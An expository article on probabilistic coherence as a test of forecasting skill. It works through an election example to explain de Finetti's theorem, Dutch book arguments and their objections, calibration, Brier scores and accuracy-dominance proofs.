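# Probabilistic coherence as a test of forecasting skill when outcomes are unknown

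## Forecasts of related events and what it means for them to be coherent

A set of probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce the whole set. People who forecast several related events often give incoherent probabilities, and arithmetic alone can show this before any outcome is known. Forecasters are usually judged by comparing their forecasts with what happened, so coherence is an appealing alternative test of skill for questions that will not resolve for decades, or ever. Researchers disagree about how useful the test is.

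Suppose three candidates are running in an election that only one can win. A forecaster gives candidate A a 40% chance of winning, candidate B a 35% chance, and "A or B wins" a 60% chance. Each number looks reasonable on its own. But A and B can't both win, so the probability of "A or B wins" should be 40% + 35% = 75%, and the forecaster's number is 15 points too low. (The amount by which a set of forecasts misses an equation like this is its residual, here 0.15.) We can tell that the forecasts are inconsistent before we know who won, but not which number is wrong. Raising the 60% to 75% would make them consistent, but so would cutting A to 25%, cutting B to 20%, or changing all three by smaller amounts.

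### Outcomes and the coherent set

An event here is anything that will turn out either true or false. Both "A wins" and "A or B wins" are events. A possible outcome is a way things could go that settles every event on the forecaster's list. Events are logically related when the truth or falsity of some restricts whether the others can be true or false. For example, "A wins" rules out "B wins" and guarantees "A or B wins", but it doesn't logically restrict whether it rains in Denver tomorrow.

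If 1 means true and 0 means false, three unrelated events could produce eight combinations of ones and zeros. For the election events, only three of those combinations are logically possible.

| Outcome | "A wins" | "B wins" | "A or B wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B wins | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither wins | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probability distribution over these outcomes assigns them three nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The probability of an event is the total weight of the rows in which it has a 1. So if the weights are a, b and c, the forecasts for the three events must be a, b and a + b, which is the weighted average of the rows. To match the forecaster's 40% for A, the top row must have weight 0.40, since no other row has a 1 in that column. The middle row must have weight 0.35 for the same reason, leaving 0.25 for "neither". The average is then (0.40, 0.35, 0.75), so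 no choice of weights gives (0.40, 0.35, 0.60).

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any finite list of events, a forecast is coherent if and only if it is a weighted average of the outcome rows. They credit this result to the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti. The forecaster's three forecasts can be plotted as a point inside a cube. Three of the cube's corners are the outcome rows, and the coherent forecasts fill the flat triangle between those corners. The forecaster's point is not on this triangle.

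Before de Finetti, the nineteenth-century logician George Boole asked how the logical relations among events constrain their frequencies, and he called these constraints "conditions of possible experience". Abramsky (2020), in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, gives a simple version. If at most K statements on a list can be true together, their probabilities cannot add up to more than K. In the election, at most one of "A wins", "B wins" and "neither wins" can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. The forecaster's 60% for "A or B wins" implies 40% for "neither wins", so the three probabilities add up to 40% + 35% + 40% = 115%, which exceeds the limit by the same 15 points.

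Boole's conditions also explain why incoherence looks like a mistake about the world and not just a broken rule. *Spooky Action at No Distance* (2016) points out that frequencies can never violate the conditions when they are all counted on a single sample. If A wins 40 elections out of 100 and B wins 35, then A or B wins 75 of them, so the total can't be 60. An incoherent forecast therefore matches no possible record of results. Frequencies from different samples can violate the conditions, however, and a forecaster who takes the 40% for A from one poll and the 60% for "A or B" from another is in roughly that position.

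The test cannot distinguish good forecasts from bad ones when there is only one uncertain event, or when the events have no logical relation to one another. Any probabilities are coherent in these cases, because every combination of outcomes is possible. When there are many related events, coherence can be hard to check. Abramsky cites a result by the philosopher of physics Itamar Pitowsky that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, even when the list contains only some basic events and their pairwise combinations ("this and that both happen"). This means that no known method is fast in every case.

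### The rules of probability

In practice people usually check coherence against the rules of probability and don't write out every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the standard axioms, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. There are three:

- No probability is negative. The forecaster's 0.40, 0.35 and 0.60 all pass.
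- Something certain to happen has probability 1. "A wins, B wins or neither does" gets 1.
- When two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. This is additivity, and it requires 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75.

The rest follows from these axioms together with a definition of conditional probability:

- The probability that an event does not happen (its complement) is 1 minus the probability that it does. If A has 0.40, "A does not win" has 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.
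- The probability of X given Y is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of Y. Under the coherent set (0.40, 0.35, 0.75), the probability that A wins, given that A or B wins, is 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53.
- Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence: multiply the hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) works this through for a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000. The chance of dying that year was 0.00873, the chance of being 75 or older was 0.06036, and 57% of those who died were 75 or older, so the chance of dying for someone in that age group was 0.57 × 0.00873 / 0.06036 = 0.082.

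Incoherent forecasts tend to make the forecasts derived from them incoherent too. Suppose the forecaster computes conditional probabilities from the original numbers. Given that A or B wins, A's chance is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 and B's is 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58. These chances should add up to 1, because exactly one of the two wins, but they add up to 1.25. A tester can therefore look for incoherence in conditional forecasts as well.

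The axioms assign 1 to certainties and 0 to impossibilities, but leave the other initial probabilities open. A forecaster who gives 2% to A, 3% to B and 5% to "A or B" is coherent, even if A is by far the most likely outcome.

### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

That last forecaster has a problem which coherence cannot detect, and there are two common ways to measure it once results come in.

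Accuracy is how close a forecast is to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 40% forecast for A scores (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 if A wins and (0 − 0.40)² = 0.16 if A loses. Squaring the difference encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Predd and colleagues calculate that someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 from announcing 60% and 0.2425 from announcing 65%.

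The score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared differences over all the categories of weather, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is double the one above when there are two categories. His example has ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time. Brier assumed that the probabilities for the categories add up to 1, so any forecaster he could score was already coherent across those categories, and he did not address how to treat one who wasn't.

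Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a probability of 30% occur in the long run. Calibration doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are well calibrated, but their average Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, and only the first forecaster helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

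Coherence differs from both, and forecasts can easily have it without the other two. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron's example of someone who gives a coin a 0.90 chance of heads and a 0.10 chance of tails. These probabilities are consistent with each other but not with the facts.

Baron also holds that perfectly calibrated judgements must be coherent. Whether this is true depends on how strictly "calibrated" is defined. Suppose that over many elections A wins a quarter of the time and B wins a quarter of the time, and that a forecaster always gives a probability of one third to each of "A wins", "B wins" and "A or B wins". The three events occur with frequencies of a quarter, a quarter and a half, so a third of all the events given one third occur. The forecaster is calibrated over the whole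 pool but incoherent. Baron's claim does hold if the forecaster has to be calibrated on each question separately, over the elections in which the same three probabilities were given together. The frequencies then all come from the same elections, so the frequency of "A or B wins" must equal the sum of the other two, and the forecaster's probabilities must add up in the same way.

An incoherent forecaster can also be more accurate than a coherent one. Consider an incoherent forecaster who gives 40% to A winning, 35% to B winning and 60% to either of them winning, and a coherent forecaster who gives 10%, 80% and 90%. If A wins, the incoherent forecaster's total Brier score is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.64 and the coherent forecaster's is 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.46, where a lower score is better.

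Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who makes a forecast each day and learns the results as they arrive must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run. The forecaster must believe this however badly the forecasts have gone so far. Dawid thought no realistic forecaster would be so confident, and he counted the theorem as a difficulty for the theory of coherence.

### Coherence and correspondence

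The psychologist Kenneth Hammond drew the same contrast when he divided the standards used in research on judgement into coherence, meaning the internal consistency of judgements, and correspondence, meaning their fit with the world. Accuracy and calibration both fall under correspondence. Hammond's "coherence" is a little broader than the definition above because it covers any comparison of a judgement with a logical or statistical model, but the probability rules are central to it. He argued that how competent people appear depends heavily on the standard used, since they tend to look irrational by coherence standards and well adapted by correspondence standards.

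Hammond also saw the practical attraction of coherence, noting that for some judgements "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact" (quoted in Dunwoody 2009, *Introduction to the special issue*). A coherence test needs neither outcomes nor a track record. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) study ways of giving more weight to coherent judges, and they say that two logically related judgements are enough to start with. One of the experiments they reanalyse has the same structure as the election. Undergraduates gave four probabilities for each of 60 topics. For one topic, these were the probabilities that the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that he was Buzz Aldrin, that he was one or the other, and that he was not Armstrong. An experimenter could compute every student's residual without knowing who was first on the moon.

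It is much less clear what the experimenter may conclude from a large residual. One possible conclusion is that the forecaster has made an error whatever the result, because someone who treats the three election forecasts as fair betting odds can be led into a sure loss, and because some coherent set of forecasts gets a better Brier score whoever wins. Another is the empirical claim that people who produce large residuals know less or reason worse, and so will be further off on other questions too. Neither conclusion entails the other. For example, the forecaster may have excellent reasons for the 40% and the 35% but have typed the 60% in a hurry.

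The evidence on whether coherence goes with accuracy is mixed. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, describe most earlier studies as finding only weak links between the two, although the exceptionally accurate forecasters in their own study did at least as well as the comparison groups on coherence tasks. Some researchers, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, reject coherence as a standard and instead assess how well a judgement works in its environment. These positions differ on whether incoherence reveals an error, a lack of skill, both or neither.

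## The betting argument: inconsistent probabilities guarantee a loss

The oldest argument that incoherence is a mistake treats a probability as a price. The philosopher Frank Ramsey made it in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and de Finetti built a theory of probability on it in 1937. If a ticket pays $1 when candidate A wins and nothing otherwise, someone who gives A a 40% chance should value it at 40 cents and be as willing to sell it as to buy it at that price. By the forecaster's own probabilities, a buyer has a 40% chance of gaining 60 cents and a 60% chance of losing 40 cents, so the expected gain is zero for both buyer and seller.

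The argument only works if the forecaster will take either side of each bet at the stated price. Someone who only buys can name prices that are far too low without risking a guaranteed loss, and someone who only sells can name prices that are far too high. If an opponent picks the side, either kind of error can lead to a guaranteed loss.

Suppose the forecaster who gives 40% to A, 35% to B and 60% to "A or B wins" treats these probabilities as prices for tickets that pay $1 if the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the standard way to exploit such prices. The opponent sells the forecaster a ticket on A for $0.40 and a ticket on B for $0.35, then buys a ticket on "A or B" from the forecaster for $0.60. The forecaster has paid $0.75 and received $0.60, and loses the $0.15 difference whoever wins, because whenever one of the forecaster's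 two tickets pays $1, the forecaster owes $1 on the ticket sold to the opponent.

| Outcome | Net cost of the tickets | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Ticket on "A or B" (sold) | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | −$0.15 | +$1 | $0 | −$1 | −$0.15 |
| B wins | −$0.15 | $0 | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.15 |
| Neither wins | −$0.15 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$0.15 |

A set of bets like this, each fair by the forecaster's own probabilities but together certain to lose the forecaster money, is called a Dutch book. The opponent doesn't need to know anything about the candidates. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that even an opponent who doesn't know the forecaster's prices could choose the right bets by chance. An opponent who knew the winner in advance could also take the forecaster's money, but the opponent would have lost those bets if someone else had won.

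When the price of "A or B" is too high, the opponent sells that ticket and buys separate tickets on A and B. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model about a stock's future return. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the adjacent range and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. An opponent who buys tickets on the two narrow ranges for $0.7833 and sells one on the combined range for $0.8167 makes 3.3 cents whatever the stock does.

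Violations of the other two axioms are even easier to exploit. A forecaster who gives 90% to something certain will sell a ticket for 90 cents that is certain to pay $1. One who gives an event a negative probability will pay people to take tickets on it. The loss can also grow with repeated bets. In *Coherence*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms imagines a bookie who values tickets on two horses at one ounce of gold each, but values a ticket on "either horse wins" at four ounces. A bettor who starts with two ounces can buy the separate tickets, sell the bookie the combined one for four ounces, and repeat the trade with twice as much gold.

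### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti's theorem is that, for any finite list of events, a set of prices admits a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent. Both directions have short proofs that represent the forecasts as a point in a cube, where the coherent forecasts fill the triangle whose corners are the three outcomes.

An incoherent forecast is a point off the triangle. Whenever a point lies outside a shape that has no dents or holes, a flat surface fits between the two, and the tilt of that surface determines the bets. In the election, the rule is to add the first two coordinates and subtract the third. This gives 0 at every outcome corner (1 + 0 − 1, 0 + 1 − 1 and 0 + 0 − 0) and 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.60 = 0.15 at the forecaster's point. The corner values are what the bundle of tickets returns in each outcome, and the value at the forecaster's point is what the bundle costs, so the sure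 loss is 0.15. The same argument works with more events, where the flat surface has more dimensions and mathematicians call it a separating hyperplane.

The other half of the argument is that coherent prices never guarantee a loss. Coherent prices are a weighted average of the outcome rows, so the cost of any bundle of tickets is the same weighted average of what the bundle returns in the various outcomes. An average can't be larger than every number in it, so there is always some outcome in which the bundle returns at least what it cost. At prices of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.75, for example, the opponent's three bets cost nothing and return nothing.

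People often leave out this second half, which John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. Hájek calls its absence a gaping loophole, because the first half alone leaves open the possibility that everyone is exposed to a sure loss, coherent or not. He compares this to arguing against breaking a rule because everyone who breaks it will eventually die, when everyone who keeps it will die too.

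The second half also gives a tester a stopping point. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that because the condition is both necessary and sufficient, a forecaster who passes cannot fail any further test of rationality on the same answers. Spot checks of individual rules don't give this assurance. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and someone gives 70% to each of "A or B wins", "B or C wins" and "A or C wins". Any two of these forecasts are coherent together. But at most two of the three events can happen, so an opponent who sells the forecaster a $1 ticket on each event at 70 cents collects $2.10 and pays out at most $2. A tester would miss this by comparing forecasts only two at a time, but would find it by searching every combination of bets.

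The assurance covers only the questions that the tester asked. The 40% for A and the 35% for B are coherent by themselves, and a problem appears only when the tester also asks about "A or B". The assurance also covers only contradictions, and Andrews stresses that coherent beliefs can still be terrible. Finding fault with a coherent set of forecasts requires some knowledge of the subject.

### Objections to the bets

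Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about what to conclude from it. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that he isn't aware of any satisfactory statement of the argument that people build on the theorem. Most of the trouble comes from the step from holding a probability to accepting the bets.

The easiest way to avoid the loss is to decline the bets, and few people meet an opponent who is looking for contradictions in their forecasts anyway. Hájek compares the threat to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which you face only if you go there and which is hardly a reason to stay at home. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to meet this objection in 1976 by imagining someone who has to post prices and then accept whatever bets an opponent chooses. They argued that incoherence would be foolish in that situation and that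 the lesson carries over to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that it doesn't carry over, because the prices that are good to post under compulsion can differ from what the person believes. If the bet is on a mathematical statement that is either provable or refutable, any price between 0 and 1 exposes the forecaster to a sure loss. It might therefore be better to guess and post 0 or 1, even when the evidence supports something in between.

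De Finetti answered by not taking the bets literally. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, he and the statistician Leonard Savage conceded in 1962 that nobody is willing to accept every bet the theory requires. They saw the bets as a way of defining probability for an idealised person who has thought the matter through. This seems like the right reply to the person who walks away, since the 40, 35 and 60 remain incompatible whether or not anyone bets. But it gives up the threat of losing money as the reason to be coherent, so another reason is needed.

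The argument also assumes that three bets the forecaster judged fair separately are fair together. This requires what philosophers call the package principle, that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values. The principle fails in some ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus and would make either of two $2 bets, but not both. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour would spoil her mood and make the second bet a bad one.

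The bus fare can even produce the numbers in the running example. Suppose a forecaster has $1, needs 40 cents to get home, and coherently believes that A has a 40% chance, B 35% and "A or B" 75%. The most this person would offer for the three tickets might well be 40, 35 and 60 cents, because 60 cents is all there is to spend. An opponent who took these offers for probabilities would see incoherence that isn't there. (The opponent also couldn't profit from it, since the forecaster wouldn't sell the "A or B" ticket for 60 cents.)

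Skyrms replies that such cases are about money, not probability. He distinguishes the physical aggregate of two bets, which is what you get by holding both, from their mathematical aggregate, a single arrangement whose value in each outcome is the sum of the two bets' values in that outcome. A sow and a boar may be worth more together than apart, and a quart of water mixed with a quart of alcohol makes less than two quarts, but neither fact refutes arithmetic. The additivity argument needs only the mathematical aggregate. An arrangement worth one unit if A or B wins is, by definition, the mathematical aggregate of one worth a unit if A wins and another worth a unit if B wins.

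This requires a unit of value that stays the same whatever the size of the stakes. De Finetti mostly relied on keeping the stakes small, although Ramsey had already noticed that people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". A more thorough approach, which also goes back to Ramsey, measures value with lotteries. The best available prize counts as 1 and the worst as 0, and something counts as 0.3 if the person is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 30% chance of the best prize and a 70% chance of the worst.

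Hájek thinks this fix may make the betting argument redundant. The usual way to define such a scale is through a theorem showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected value with coherent probabilities. Anyone who accepts those conditions has therefore already accepted coherence, without the betting argument. Skyrms largely agrees, and says that critics of Dutch books who want to be more than superficial must also address the theory of value.

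These problems with money matter less for forecasting than for philosophy, because they mainly undermine the practice of inferring someone's beliefs from the bets they accept. A forecaster who types "60%" into a form is reporting a probability without placing a bet, and has no obvious reason to report anything else.

### Sure gains

Incoherent probabilities can also guarantee the forecaster a profit. If the opponent in the election example takes the other side of all three bets, buying the tickets on A and B for a total of $0.75 and selling the one on "A or B" for $0.60, the forecaster makes 15 cents in every outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek turned this into a parallel "Czech Book" argument. Some set of bets at a person's prices guarantees them a profit if and only if the person is incoherent. So if the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the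 rules of probability, the possibility of a sure gain seems an equally good reason to break them.

Hájek also broke the tie by supposing that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. If a coherent forecaster gives A 40%, and a careless opponent sells them a ticket on A for 30 cents and later buys one back for 50, the forecaster would accept both trades and make 20 cents for certain. Anyone can therefore make a sure gain, but only incoherent forecasters can face a sure loss, because a coherent forecaster who accepts nothing worse than a fair bet can't end up with a set of bets that always loses.

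I take it that this repairs the argument's logic without making it much more frightening.

An incoherent forecaster who expects to meet only generous opponents has no reason to fear losing money. But against an opponent who is trying to win, the forecaster can profit only if the opponent makes a mistake.

### Prices for buying only

The argument so far assumes that a forecaster buys and sells each ticket at the same price. The statistician Cedric Smith dropped this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley later developed the idea into a full theory. In Smith's version, a forecaster names a lower and an upper probability. Buying the ticket is attractive at prices below the lower one, and selling it is attractive at prices above the upper one. At prices in between, the forecaster may abstain.

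This changes which numbers lead to a loss. Suppose someone gives 40% to A, 35% to B and 15% to "neither wins", totalling 90%. If these are two-sided prices, an opponent buys all three tickets for 90 cents and collects $1. If they are only buying prices, the forecaster never has to sell at them, and the missing 10% expresses caution. The original 40, 35 and 60 also cause no sure loss as buying prices, because the opponent can no longer buy the "A or B" ticket for 60 cents. They are still odd, because the forecaster would pay 75 cents for the separate A and B tickets but no more than 60 for a single ticket that pays the same in every outcome. Walley has a stricter condition that rules this out.

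De Finetti and Savage thought the gap between the two prices was a mistake, and Vicig and Seidenfeld retell their example in euros. A person may buy any of 200 tickets. One hundred of them pay €100 each if some event happens, and their prices run from €1 to €100 in €1 steps. The other hundred have the same prices but pay €100 each if the event doesn't happen. Someone with a single probability of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. Someone with a lower probability of 0.53 and an upper probability of 0.73 buys only 53 and 27, and ends up €90 worse off than the first person whether or not the event happens. The 20 tickets that the second person didn't buy cost €910 in total, and exactly ten of them would have paid out in either case, for a total of €1,000.

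Vicig and Seidenfeld call this reading of Smith's theory unacceptable because it has the cautious person consider each ticket in isolation. Their complaint seems fair. A ticket for the event at €54 and one against it at €37 may each look doubtful, but together they cost €91 and always pay €100, so caution about the event is no reason to refuse the pair. When someone has separate buying and selling prices, a package can be worth more to them than the sum of what they would pay for its parts.

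De Finetti also replied that an interval describes incomplete knowledge of one's own opinion. If we know only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, we can put bounds on its area, but the triangle still has a definite area. Whether or not he is right, a tester has to make clear what the numbers mean. An answer of 60% for "A or B" contradicts the 40% and the 35% if it is a best estimate, but not if it is a cautious minimum.

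### Valuing one thing in two ways

The bets may still show what is wrong with incoherence, even if the loss of money isn't the problem. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", and only then mentioned the cunning bettor. Skyrms takes the bettor to be a dramatic device and the Dutch book to be a symptom of the deeper problem. In the election, the forecaster values an offer of $1 if either A or B wins at 75 cents when it is described as a ticket on A together with a ticket on B, but at 60 cents when it is described as a ticket on "A or B". The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency".

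This reading avoids several objections, because the forecaster has valued one thing in two ways whether or not anyone offers a bet, and whether the bets would lose or make money. It still depends on the package principle, because someone who denies that the two tickets together are worth 75 cents also denies having given two values.

It also doesn't fit every case of incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has some doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps having never heard of its proof. This person violates the axiom about certainties if that axiom covers mathematical truths, but has given only one number to one statement. Hájek adds that two logically equivalent descriptions are still two descriptions, and that failing to notice their equivalence may be a gap in someone's logic more than a contradiction. This is a serious point about long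 or complicated lists of events, but it doesn't help much with "A or B wins", where a forecaster can see the connection after a moment's thought.

In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, the philosopher David Christensen (1996) wanted to remove preferences from the argument altogether. He begins with a person who is more confident of P than of "P or Q", such as a forecaster who gives 65% to "A wins" and 60% to "A or B wins". This seems wrong in much the same way as believing P while disbelieving "P or Q", and it doesn't seem to be a flaw in what the person wants. So Christensen says only that a probability "sanctions" certain bets as fair, whether or not the person would make them. He considers a simple agent who values only money, and every dollar equally. He argues that if this agent's probabilities sanction bets that are logically guaranteed to lose, the probabilities themselves are defective,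 and would be just as defective in anyone else.

Critics answer that probabilities justify bets only in combination with preferences, so the defect might lie in the combination. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Christensen (2001) himself describes the link to preferences as a difficulty for the usual Dutch book arguments. The philosopher Brian Hedden found a problem in the idea of a fair bet. To work out that 40 cents is a fair price for the ticket on A, we have to give A's losing a weight of 60%, which already assumes that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1. Someone who rejected that rule would have no reason to accept the argument's starting prices.

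### A conflict in the forecaster or an error about the world

The opponent in the election example uses no facts about the candidates except that only one can win, so the Dutch book by itself shows that the forecaster's three probabilities conflict, but not whether any of them is far from what the polls support. Hájek says the fault is supposed to be internal to a person's degrees of belief, and that the person could in principle find it by reasoning alone.

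The argument also shows that the forecaster is wrong about the world if we assume that the three events have correct probabilities, such as long-run frequencies or the probabilities that the evidence best supports. Correct probabilities must satisfy additivity, and the forecaster's numbers miss it by 15 points. The errors in the three numbers must therefore total at least 15 points, so at least one number is wrong by 5 points or more. Andrews and Sarkar show in general that the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar staked equals the smallest amount by which the worst forecast could be off. Here the profit is 15 cents on three $1 tickets, or 5 cents per dollar, which matches the 5-point error.

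De Finetti would have rejected the premise, because he held that probabilities are degrees of belief and that no event has a correct one. But he had his own worry about the bets, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. A forecaster's announced prices might reflect guesses about what the opponent thinks. A forecaster who believes A has a 40% chance, but expects the opponent to be eager to buy tickets on A, does better to announce 45%. De Finetti therefore proposed a second test of coherence, which uses the Brier score without an opponent.

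## The accuracy argument: a better forecast exists whatever happens

If the three election events have true probabilities, the forecaster who gives 40% to A, 35% to B and 60% to "A or B" is off by at least 15 points in total, and by at least 5 points on one event. If p and q are the true probabilities of "A wins" and "B wins", then "A or B wins" has probability p + q, and the three errors are 0.40 − p, 0.35 − q and 0.60 − (p + q). Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.15 for any p and q, so the sizes of the errors add up to at least 0.15.

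This is only a lower bound. If the true probabilities are 40%, 35% and 75%, the forecaster made one error of 15 points. If they are 35%, 30% and 65%, the forecaster made three errors of 5 points each. If they are 10%, 80% and 90%, the errors total 105 points. The three forecasts give no reason to prefer one of these possibilities over the others.

The bound also assumes that true probabilities exist. This election happens only once, so it has no long-run frequency, and some people would say that the only true probabilities are 1 for whatever happens and 0 for whatever doesn't. The bound would still hold in that case, but it would no longer distinguish incoherent forecasters from coherent ones. The incoherent forecaster's errors would total 1.35 or 1.45, depending on who wins, while those of a coherent forecaster who says 40%, 35% and 75% would total between 1.2 and 1.5. De Finetti, who denied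 that events have correct probabilities, needed an argument that compares forecasts only with outcomes and with one another.

### A correction that always scores better

Suppose the forecaster lowers A and B by five percentage points each and raises "A or B" by five. The forecasts are now 35%, 30% and 65%, which are coherent. The table shows the total Brier score for the three events, where lower is better.

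| Outcome | Original (40%, 35%, 60%) | Corrected (35%, 30%, 65%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.36 + 0.1225 + 0.16 = 0.6425 | 0.4225 + 0.09 + 0.1225 = 0.635 | −0.0075 |
| B wins | 0.16 + 0.4225 + 0.16 = 0.7425 | 0.1225 + 0.49 + 0.1225 = 0.735 | −0.0075 |
| Neither wins | 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.36 = 0.6425 | 0.1225 + 0.09 + 0.4225 = 0.635 | −0.0075 |

The total score improves by 0.0075 whoever wins, although the score on a single event can get worse. The original forecasts are therefore dominated, meaning that another set scores better in every possible outcome. The forecaster could have made this improvement before the election, without learning anything about the candidates.

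This follows from geometry if the three forecasts are plotted as a point in a cube. The total Brier score is then the squared distance from that point to the corner for the outcome that occurs. The coherent forecasts form a triangle whose corners are the possible outcomes, and the corrected forecast of 35%, 30% and 65% is the point on the triangle closest to the original forecast. The line joining the two forecasts meets the triangle at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the original forecast to any corner of the triangle is the squared length of that line plus the squared distance from the corrected forecast to the same corner. The squared length of the line is 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075, so the corrected forecast's Brier score is lower by 0.0075 whatever happens.

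Replacing a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set is a coherent correction, which researchers often call coherentization. Most other ways of restoring coherence don't guarantee a better score in every outcome. Raising "A or B" to 75% and leaving the rest alone lowers the total score to 0.545 if A wins and 0.645 if B wins, but increases it to 0.845 if neither does. Any forecast that beats the original in all three outcomes has to change all three numbers. For example, the 35% for B and the 60% for "A or B" are coherent by themselves, so if the 40% for A stays fixed, no change to the other two can improve their combined score in every outcome.

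The coherent forecasts that beat the original whatever happens are all within one percentage point of 35%, 30% and 65% on each number. When a forecast is more incoherent, the coherent forecasts that beat it can differ more from each other. Predd and colleagues consider an event E that can happen only if F happens, and someone who gives 95% to E and 55% to F. The total Brier score is 0.205 if both happen, 1.105 if only F does and 1.205 if neither does. A forecast of 60% for E and 90% for F scores 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17, which is better each time. The nearest coherent forecast, 75% for both, also beats the original in every case, with scores of 0.125, 0.625 and 1.125. These two forecasts are 15 points apart on both events.

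### The theorem for other scores

The accuracy argument works for many scores besides the Brier score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually hold, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave A a 40% chance of winning scores −ln 0.40 = 0.92 if A wins and −ln 0.60 = 0.51 if A loses.

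Predd and colleagues prove a theorem about strictly proper scores that are continuous, meaning that a small change in a forecast never makes the score jump, and additive, meaning that the total is the sum of the scores for the separate events. For any finite list of events:

- For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores strictly better in every possible outcome.
- For a coherent set of forecasts, no other set scores at least as well in every possible outcome.

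The proof generalises the picture of the cube and the triangle.

1. Treat each outcome row as a point. The coherent forecasts make up what mathematicians call the convex hull of these points, and an incoherent forecast f lies outside it.
2. Turn the score into a kind of distance. Let φ(x) be minus the score that someone expects from believing and announcing x. Strict propriety makes φ curve upwards everywhere, so it lies above each of its tangent lines. The height of φ at y above its tangent at x is φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), which is zero if y = x and positive otherwise. Adding these heights over all the events gives d(y, x), a quantity known as a Bregman divergence. If the outcome is v, the total score of a forecast x is d(v, x) plus an amount that depends only on v. For the Brier score, φ(x) = x² − x, d is the ordinary squared distance and the extra amount is zero.
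3. Find the coherent forecast g with the smallest d(g, f). There is exactly one, because the convex hull has no dents or holes and d curves upwards.
4. Pick any coherent forecast y and move slightly from g towards it. The new point is still coherent, so it can't be closer to f than g is. Working out the rate of change at g then gives d(y, f) ≥ d(y, g) + d(g, f). This is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, with an inequality because the angle at g can be wider than a right angle.
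5. Each outcome is itself a coherent forecast, the one made by somebody who is certain of it. Putting the outcome v in place of y shows that f scores worse than g by at least d(g, f), whatever v is.

The improvement in Brier score is the same for every outcome of the election because the nearest coherent point is inside the triangle. It can vary when that point is on an edge. For example, someone who gives 10% to A and 0% to both B and "A or B" should move to 5% for A, 0% for B and 5% for "A or B". This lowers the total Brier score by 0.005 if A wins or neither candidate does, and by 0.105 if B wins.

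The second half of the theorem follows from strict propriety. Coherent forecasts come from some probability distribution over the outcomes, and their expected total score under that distribution is strictly better than that of any other forecasts. A rival set that scored at least as well in every outcome would have at least as good an expected score, which is a contradiction.

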